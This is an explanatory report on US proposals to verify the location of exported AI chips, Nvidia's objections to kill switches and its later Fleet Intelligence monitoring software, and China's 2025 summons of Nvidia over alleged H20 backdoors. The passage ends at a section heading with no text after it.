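# Nvidia's and China's reactions to proposals for tracking AI chips

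## What would proposals to track AI chips require?

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Data centers hold thousands of them, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones. The US government has restricted their export to China since 2022. Since 2025, members of Congress have also proposed requiring chips sold abroad to have some way of showing that they are still where they should be. Nvidia objected publicly and later built its own monitoring software. China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. The proposals changed considerably between 2025 and 2026, and they never required some of the things people feared.

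### Export limits and diversion

The limits exist to keep adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Politicians tend to describe this goal in military terms. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, said that the country needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

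An export license, though, controls only where a chip goes first. A company in Singapore or Malaysia may lawfully receive chips that a company in Shanghai may not, and the license gives the exporter and the US Commerce Department no way to know whether the buyer then ships them on. Moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed is called diversion. CSET says that diversion indisputably happens but that its volume is unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that it happens. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that smugglers were, "regretfully", moving computers with Nvidia chips inside, as reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

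On March 25, 2026, the Justice Department announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national who had allegedly plotted to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* gives these figures, which work out to more than $280,000 per chip. That is closer to the price of a whole server, so the 600 may be servers. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

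Chinese developers can get around the controls without moving any chips, by using American chips remotely. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also complained at the December hearing that they do this through data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Malaysian data center that rents its chips to a Chinese developer would pass every location check, because the chips never leave the building.

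### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House on May 15, 2025. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is the co-lead, and the eight original sponsors are split evenly between the parties. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate companion bill, according to a bill summary from the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

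The bill identifies chips by their export-control classification. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of May 2025 lists numbers 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and related products. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a narrower version as an addition to the annual defense bill. That version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers only products designed or marketed for data centers and excludes central processing units and network switch chips.

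The larger change is that the bill no longer specifically requires location verification. The May 2025 version would have required every covered chip to have security mechanisms "that implement location verification" before it left the country. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would have Commerce require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" now lists periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site first. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) counts about four options in the committee's text, any one of which would meet the requirement.

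Huizenga's June amendment sets out four verification methods that Commerce could use. One is audits. Another is periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, made by a company headquartered in America, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce could accept these declarations only if the American company or its subsidiaries keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The third method is location signals, which the amendment describes as "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". The fourth is any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

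The Secretary of Commerce, not the exporter or the buyer, chooses the mechanism. The June amendment lets the Secretary set different mechanisms for different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion, and waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and certain other conditions are met. So the bill, though commonly called a chip-tracking law, could under its 2026 wording take effect for some buyers without any of their chips sending a signal.

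Audits may not be enough to detect diverted chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that a buyer with advance notice can move incriminating goods before the inspectors arrive. The Washington Examiner describes defendants who allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to lift and reattach labels, presumably to make it seem that machines sent elsewhere were present. Inspectors would miss this if they only counted boxes, but would probably detect it if they required a signed reply from each machine.

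The deadlines have also slipped.

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce sets up reporting of diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce finishes its study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it judges appropriate | Must do so within 2 years of the study | May do so within 2 years of the study |

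Under the later text, stronger mechanisms might not arrive until four years after enactment, or at all, since "shall" has become "may". Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the periods, which is a reasonable guess. At least the first extension came early, since a draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), dated August 29, already allowed one year instead of 180 days. All these periods are maximums, and Commerce could move faster.

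The committee made the bill's reporting requirement stricter. The 2025 text obliged license holders to report only when they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March 2026 text calls for a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted, even without evidence of diversion. Huizenga's June amendment softens this by saying that the final rule "may include" such a requirement.

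The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance in *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Since then, its most likely route into law has been the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was still stalled.

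Scott endorsed the chip measures on the morning of the December hearing, which seems to have removed the last obstacle. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes this as the first time he had signaled support for them. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and he agreed to attach three bills. These are the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. The final text of the defense bill had not appeared as of December 4, so it was uncertain which list of mechanisms and which deadlines would survive. Faisal's summary has Commerce requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring",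 which fits the looser wording of 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat and a supporter of all three bills, wants a stricter requirement that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

### Checking location by reply time

Of the methods on the list, only the location signal has caused the argument. It locates a chip by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message, and does not use GPS. CSET compared it with other ways of finding a chip, such as video inspections and inventory software, and judged it the most robust and feasible when backed up by physical inspections.

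A landmark server is a computer whose position the checker knows. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against its record for that chip. Because the number is fresh each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and because only that chip holds the key, no other computer can answer in its place. Engineers call a signed proof of this kind attestation: a cryptographically signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software. (The bill uses "attestations" for the company declarations described above, which are a different thing.)

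The delay then limits the distance, since no signal can outrun light. In optical fiber signals cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × reply time in ms ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 5 ms. The signal can have covered at most 1,000 km round trip, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. Even Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would need close to 20 ms, so the chip is not in mainland China. This conclusion would hold even if a smuggler somehow replaced all the fiber with radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, because the limit would rise only to 750 km.

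The same reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 km away, is also well inside the circle, as is a good part of Sumatra. The reply is enough for a regulator who only wants to know that the chip is not in China. To confirm that the chip is in the particular country or facility named in a license, the regulator would need a faster reply or more servers. Each server's reply would give another circle, and the chip would be somewhere in the overlap.

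A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature, all of which add delay regardless of how far away the chip is. If the Singapore server waits 25 ms for a reply, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km, whether in Hainan or in the building next to the server. Because the chip might be in China or just behind a congested network, the sensible response is to measure again and then perhaps send someone to check. CSET therefore treats the method as a source of leads for inspectors.

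It is hard to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is, because anyone can add delay to a response but nobody can remove the delay caused by distance. To make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to Singapore, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and place a second device near the server to respond in its place. The alternative would be to keep the chip offline and hope that nobody investigates why it isn't responding. Industry and researchers disagree about how secure the keys are, how accurate the measurements would be in practice and what the system would cost.

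### Location verification, backdoors and kill switches

Much of the dispute over chip tracking comes from treating three different functions as one. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is in the country or facility where it should be. A backdoor is a hidden way to reach or control a device without its owner's knowledge or consent. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely.

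| Function | Does the owner know? | Can the owner refuse? | Can an outsider change what the chip does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Yes, if the seller discloses it | Usually, by blocking the signal, though a report may follow | No |
| Backdoor | No | No | Often, though some backdoors only let an outsider read data |
| Kill switch | Sometimes | No, or it would not work | Yes |

The categories can overlap. A kill switch that the seller keeps secret is also a backdoor, and so is a location check that reports to a foreign server without telling the owner. Disclosure is therefore much of what separates location verification from a backdoor, but buyers still have to trust that the software does only what the seller says.

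No version of the bill requires remote shutdown, but the May 2025 text could have led to it. That text required Commerce to conduct a one-year study that included "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase that easily covers disabling them. Commerce then had to impose any of the studied mechanisms it judged appropriate. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment drops that phrase. It also states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", a mechanism that meaningfully weakens the chip's cybersecurity, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a set area.

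Read strictly, the clause says that Congress is not ordering a kill switch, but it does not forbid one. The amendment still directs Commerce to study "any other method" it considers appropriate against unauthorized use. The 2025 text, which was the version before Congress when Nvidia and the Chinese authorities first responded, had no such clause.

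## What did Nvidia reject, and what has it built since?

In public, Nvidia objected mainly to remote shutdown and hidden access, and said little about verifying chips' locations. Its fullest statement was a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on August 5, 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company. Within sixteen months, Nvidia had released software that reports on its chips to a central service and told one class of foreign customers that they must use it.

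### Reber's argument

Reber opposes kill switches and any other mechanism inside a GPU that would let an outsider shut it down remotely "without user knowledge and consent". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia is known for.) His argument rests on defense in depth, the security principle that a system should have several layers of protection so that no single weakness can bring it down. A kill switch defeats this principle because whoever controls it can override all the other layers. A hospital could guard its network well and still lose its scanners if someone stole the shutdown command. Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, which suggests how far he thinks the damage could spread.

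He then argues that attackers would find and use such a control, so building one in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", whatever the government's reasons for wanting it. He recalls Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in computer processors that became public in 2018, and says governments and industry worked together to eliminate the risk. Deliberately adding a weakness would reverse that policy, and the chip's owner could not patch out a weakness wired into the hardware.

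Reber's historical evidence is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption, but the government could obtain the keys and read the messages, an arrangement known as key escrow. He says that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system, that key escrow created a central target for adversaries, and that users lost confidence simply because the government had access. He expects built-in controls to cause the same loss of confidence now, writing that they would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and harm the country's economy and security.

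### How far the argument reaches

Reber's argument against a kill switch is strong, because the owner could not remove the control and one stolen command could do great damage. He was responding to a real proposal. The version of the Chip Security Act then before Congress told the Commerce Department to study ways of modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. But he exaggerates the range of machines at risk. The bill covered only export-controlled chips, while the casino machines and game consoles on his list mostly run on much weaker ones.

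He also cannot object to every central point of trust, because Nvidia's customers already depend on one. Recent Nvidia chips prove their identity with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. If someone stole the secrets behind those certificates, the proofs would be worthless. Customers accept this risk, presumably because a forged identity does far less harm than a forged shutdown order.

An attacker could do less with a disclosed location check. Someone who broke into it might make a chip appear to be in the wrong place, or steal a list of where thousands of chips are, but couldn't stop a scanner from working. A foreign intelligence service would probably value that list.

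Another difference is that the most likely attacker would be a smuggler trying to fool the check, rather than a saboteur trying to exploit it. The Clipper Chip's history fits this case better than it fits Reber's. In the best-known attack on the chip, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, a user could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. The attack gives reason to doubt that a location check would work against a determined smuggler, but it is not evidence that the check would endanger honest owners.

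The point about trust applies more strongly to location checks. A foreign buyer may suspect that a program sold as a location check also does other things, and Nvidia would lose the sale even if the suspicion was wrong. Reber acknowledges that some people already suspect Nvidia's chips of containing kill switches. Published code and outside testing could reduce such suspicion, but a buyer who distrusts the American government may not trust the testers either.

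Reber did leave room for some monitoring. Supporters of chip controls had pointed out that people can locate or wipe their phones remotely. He replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and added that Nvidia had always supported diagnostic and monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. Finding a lost phone is a location check, so he accepted location checks as long as they are optional software that the user knows about and controls. He did not discuss location checks that the owner knows about but may not refuse, which the bill would have required.

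### The December 2025 software

Four months later, Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Nvidia had reportedly been demonstrating the feature privately for some months but had not released it. Customers would choose whether to install it. The software would use the chip's confidential computing functions, which protect data during processing and support attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and software. It would then estimate the chip's location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, the reply-time method that the bill's supporters had in mind.

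An Nvidia official told Reuters that the location estimate would be about as accurate as those of other internet-based services. Such services usually identify the right country and often the right city, but not the building. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not to confirm that a chip was in the data center named on its export license.

Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The official said Nvidia was examining options for the older chips. The H20 and H200, the two chips at the center of the argument over sales to China, are both Hopper chips, so they would not be the first to get the feature.

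Nvidia hardly mentioned location in its own announcement. It called the product an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping data centers running well. Operators could use it to track spikes in power use, find hot spots before they shortened a chip's life, and check that all their machines had the same settings. A small program on each machine, called an agent, would send these readings to an Nvidia cloud service, where the customer could view them on a dashboard, worldwide or by site. Nvidia said the agent would only read data and could not change a GPU's configuration or operation. The company also said it planned to publish the agent's source code.

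In the same announcement, Nvidia denied that its GPUs have "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The denial of tracking covered only hardware, and the company was describing software that could help track chips. Its denial of remote shutdown was broader. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* quotes a statement in which Nvidia said that no feature in its GPUs allows "Nvidia or a remote actor" to disable them.

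This also limited what Nvidia could do about smuggling. The news site Tom's Hardware pointed out that if Nvidia discovered some of its GPUs in China, it could not switch them off, though it could probably use the data to work out how they had got there. As long as installation was voluntary, Nvidia was unlikely to discover many, because smugglers had no reason to install the agent. Nor would removing the agent prove smuggling, since a company might remove it just because it no longer liked it.

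### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia released the product for general use in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (May 13, 2026) lists the cloud companies Lambda and IREN as early customers. The service is free to companies that own, operate or rent Nvidia's data-center GPUs.

According to Nvidia's release post, attestation runs once a day or whenever the customer asks. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, signed with certificates stored on the chip, and sends them to an Nvidia service. The service compares them with the expected values for that chip and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

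Passing the check does not show where the GPU is. To show that, Nvidia would have to combine the signature with a timed reply or some other evidence. Its release post mentions neither reply times nor smuggling. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers sort their machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centers, states or countries. A newly enrolled machine appears as unassigned until the customer puts it in a zone. The dashboard would therefore list a machine under Malaysia because the customer had assigned it to that zone.

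The service does hold some location data. According to the release notes for version 1.9, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* developers renamed a data field from "geoLocation" to "location", and similarly renamed a separate field for the location of a compute zone. Nvidia could use the two fields to compare where a machine seems to be with where its owner says it is. This check would be useful only if the machine's location is measured rather than supplied by the customer, and the field names don't show which it is.

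Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent's code is public, so a dishonest operator could in principle write a version that reports Hopper machines it no longer has. Because Hopper chips provide no signature, the check that would expose this trick on a Blackwell chip can't be used.

### From an option to a requirement

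In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing the Bloomberg report, said the requirement was meant to give Nvidia another way to monitor where its chips are. A provider could still decline, but would not become an official partner. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) described another new condition from the same week, requiring foreign cloud providers to earn 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

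Then, on November 30, Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. Nvidia now described the product as a secure tool that lets customers verify "the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Nvidia also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg's reporters, cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), saw the wider overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

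Much of the pressure came from Congress. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling of chips to China, and lawmakers wanted to know what Nvidia had done to prevent it. Nvidia made its announcement one day before House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, as Mollman reported, and three days before the Senate hearing. The Commerce Department had also acted, with a new rule on remote access to chips that IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) dates to November 16.

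The requirement makes Fleet Intelligence more useful against smuggling, mainly because it makes missing reports a reason to investigate. Suppose a Malaysian provider has enrolled 4,000 chips and 500 of them stop reporting in the same week. When the software was voluntary, Nvidia could conclude little from this. If the provider has to keep the software running, it must account for those chips, even if they are only broken or switched off, and Nvidia can send someone to look. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act similarly calls for a report when nobody can confirm that a chip has stayed where it should.

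The passage on Fleet Intelligence in Nvidia's announcement gives no start date or penalty for refusing, and it does not specify whether the rule covers chips that customers already own. It also leaves "non-US Neocloud" undefined, so it is unclear whether the term includes an American company that rents out chips from a data center in Johor, or a Malaysian telecom company that rents out GPUs as a sideline. It is also unclear how the records would reach BIS. Customers can download their inventory from Fleet Intelligence as a spreadsheet file that anyone can edit, so an auditor would do better to get the data directly from Nvidia.

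The requirement covers only non-US neoclouds, which leaves out universities, companies that run their own servers and the large American cloud providers. It also leaves out the distributors and shell companies through which chips can disappear before anyone installs them in a data center, and a smuggler who never intends to run a cloud business would have no reason to enroll.

Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the number is growing. That is substantial for a product that became generally available in May, but fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" that Nvidia says it operates in its own cloud. The company did not say how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States or how many are recent enough for attestation, so the figure shows that the software works at scale but not how much of the diversion problem it covers.

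### Is required software still optional?

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony on December 3 that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). A year earlier, the company had presented the same product as a way to save energy and avoid breakdowns. Huang added that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", and that industry and government would have to work together.

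The software was probably meant for both maintenance and detecting smuggling from early on, and Nvidia probably advertised maintenance because that would not alarm its foreign customers. Reuters reported that Nvidia was already demonstrating the location feature privately in 2025, which makes it doubtful that Nvidia built an ordinary maintenance tool and found a use for it against smuggling only once Congress began to press the company. The two purposes are compatible, because a company that wants to know whether its chips are overheating also needs to know which chips it has.

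The requirement is harder to reconcile with Reber's post. Fleet Intelligence still meets most of his terms. It is software, and its use is not secret. The customer installs it, can set how long Nvidia's service keeps the data, and can revoke the tokens used to enroll machines. But it is no longer really optional for a non-US neocloud. The provider may agree to it in a contract, but only because it needs advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs.

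Some buyers will readily accept monitoring if it helps them get an export license, though they don't want it for its own sake. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new American export rules could slow down business with honest customers, but said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

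Requiring neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence weakens Reber's answer about phones more than his security argument. He distinguished phone tracking from a backdoor partly because phone tracking is optional, and Nvidia can no longer say that about the software it requires of neoclouds. But the danger he described came from controls that are hidden or can shut a machine down, and a contract adds neither feature to Fleet Intelligence. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Fleet Intelligence is now closer to a location tracker that a lender requires in a financed car, which many drivers would dislike but which cannot stop the car or cause a crash.

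The requirement creates a smaller version of the central risk Reber warned about. As more providers enroll, Nvidia's service will hold a fuller inventory of the world's rented AI chips, which a thief could get by breaking into that one service. Attackers could also target the agent. Nvidia's version only reads data, but an attacker who slipped a tampered version into an update might be able to do more, in many data centers at once. The published source code makes such tampering easier to catch if customers check that the program they install matches it.

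## Why did China summon Nvidia and discourage purchases of its chips?

Reber published his post five days after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. The CAC has not publicly shown that the H20 has a backdoor, but over the following months Chinese authorities reportedly steered companies away from Nvidia's chips, mostly through private guidance.

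### The summons of July 31, 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with US export limits. Washington blocked the chip anyway in April 2025, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The Trump administration reversed that decision in mid-July. China summoned Nvidia about two weeks later, as Tang reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, because Chinese demand was strong, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025).

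The CAC's statement said that "serious security issues" had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips, but didn't describe any. It then accurately noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, as the Chip Security Act was before Congress. The week before, the White House had also published an AI Action Plan that told officials to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on AI chips. The word "existing" could easily have made a suspicious reader in Beijing wonder what features the chips already had. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement, quotes the plan at length, and describes the American proposals as the CAC's key reason for acting.

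Finally, the CAC claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. Translations differ on whether the chips contain these technologies. In TRT World's version they do, while in Geopolitechs' version the technologies for such chips are "already mature", which could be true even if no H20 contained them. The CAC did not name the experts. Tang quotes Bill Foster, the physicist and congressman who co-leads the Chip Security Act, as saying in May that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Such a remark expresses confidence in what engineers could build but is not evidence about the H20.

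In Chinese law, a summons (*yuetan*) is an interview that a regulator can demand, and is not normally a penalty. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies an article in each that lets officials summon a company after finding a significant risk and make it fix the problem. The articles apply to companies that operate networks, process data or handle personal information, which does not describe a chipmaker very well, because Nvidia's Chinese customers run the machines and process the data.

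Another article of the Cybersecurity Law does cover defective products. If a company refuses to correct a flaw, or the flaw causes harm, officials can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The maximum, about $70,000, is trivial for Nvidia.

The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023, the CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on March 31 and failed the company on May 21. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them. The CAC did not mention a review when it summoned Nvidia, and it does not appear to have opened one in the sixteen months since.

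Nvidia had to explain the alleged risks and submit "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia publicly replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It did not say in that reply whether software could locate a chip, which is a separate question. By December, Nvidia was offering software that could do so.

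### Is there any evidence of a backdoor?

The CAC published no technical evidence with its statement. It does not appear to have published any since, or announced a finding for or against Nvidia. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said he was "skeptical" of a deliberate hardware backdoor because the announcement had so little detail. A reader quoted him in a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's short post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

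Other readers raised technical doubts. A GPU connects to the network through its server, so an operator who blocks outside traffic also blocks any shutdown command. A designer could get around this by making the chip require regular signed permission to keep working, but operators would notice when they took their machines offline and the chips stopped working. A shutdown hidden in a software update, or triggered by particular data, would be harder to rule out.

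Chinese companies had bought H20s before the April ban, so the CAC should have had plenty of chips to examine. A laboratory could grind a chip down layer by layer and look for unexplained circuits, or record everything a server sends out. Chinese intelligence might keep quiet about a backdoor it had found, so the lack of published evidence doesn't rule one out. Still, the CAC made its accusation in public, and it would have had good reason to publish proof that could embarrass Washington and put off buyers in other countries.

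### Guidance against the H20 and its successors

No Chinese agency appears to have published an order against buying the H20. The closest public statement is a warning that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, posted on WeChat on July 21, ten days before the summons. It said that foreign-made chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. The warning did not ban any product, but according to Geopolitechs, it suggested that people in key confidential positions could use Chinese chips and operating systems.

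The more specific reports rely on unnamed sources. On August 12, 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using H20s. The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

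The Financial Times reported a broader campaign. According to Fudzilla's summary, the CAC gave large internet platforms "window guidance", meaning informal instructions from a regulator, to freeze their H20 purchases. The platforms included TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the e-commerce company Alibaba. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, supported the CAC. Companies held off on purchases or cut their orders, according to Tom's Hardware. These articles all rely on the Financial Times report, so their agreement does not make it more certain.

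In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies, again including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer chip that Nvidia had made for China. If the report was right, the guidance had become firmer and now covered a chip that the CAC had not publicly accused of having a backdoor.

### Slow sales of the H200

The United States agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much stronger than the H20. Chinese officials have said little about it. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought several H200s, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said she was "not aware of the specific situation", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

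In April 2026, the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to Chinese companies. A Chinese analyst quoted by the state-run Global Times pointed to uncertainty about American policy and security concerns as reasons. By mid-July, deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official cited in Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026).

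*H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, cites unnamed sources who said in August that ByteDance and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. It also reports that the US had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese buyer, so each company had received about a tenth of its limit. It is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to Chinese reluctance and how much to American licensing.

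Nvidia's accounts show that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent, or under $890 million, of its $89 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter reported in August. In the next quarter, which ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips such as the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported.

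Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and at the time its interim chief executive, told analysts on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and expected no revenue from them. The halt is poor evidence of a new Chinese instruction because it may well have had an American cause. Kress announced it a day after the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules, while Nvidia was under heavy pressure from Congress.

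### Beijing's response to Nvidia's monitoring

Chinese officials do not appear to have commented on Fleet Intelligence or on Nvidia's decision to require foreign neoclouds to use it. On December 3, a reporter asked Mao about Huang's closed-door session with House members. Mao did not know the details but said that China's position on American chip controls was consistent, according to 新京报's *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026). A month earlier, Mao had given a similar answer about Nvidia's reported cap on how much business some data-center partners can do with Chinese companies. According to 每经网's *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (2026), Mao added that all parties should cooperate on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms.

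The Chinese technology press covered the requirement. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) says that Fleet Intelligence should not be understood as a GPS locator built into the chip or a remote shutdown system. The description is careful and much calmer than the CAC's language in 2025, but it is not evidence of the government's view.

China's commerce ministry did threaten retaliation that month, but over a rule the US Commerce Department issued on November 16 to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centers. Such rentals had been legal, even for Nvidia's most advanced chips (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026). The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

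The ministry replied the next day that if the US persisted, China would "take countermeasures" to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both ministries objected to the loss of access to computing power, thirteen days before Nvidia announced its requirement. The two issues could still become linked because, as Martin reported, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would also apply the remote-access rules worldwide.

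### What were China's motives?

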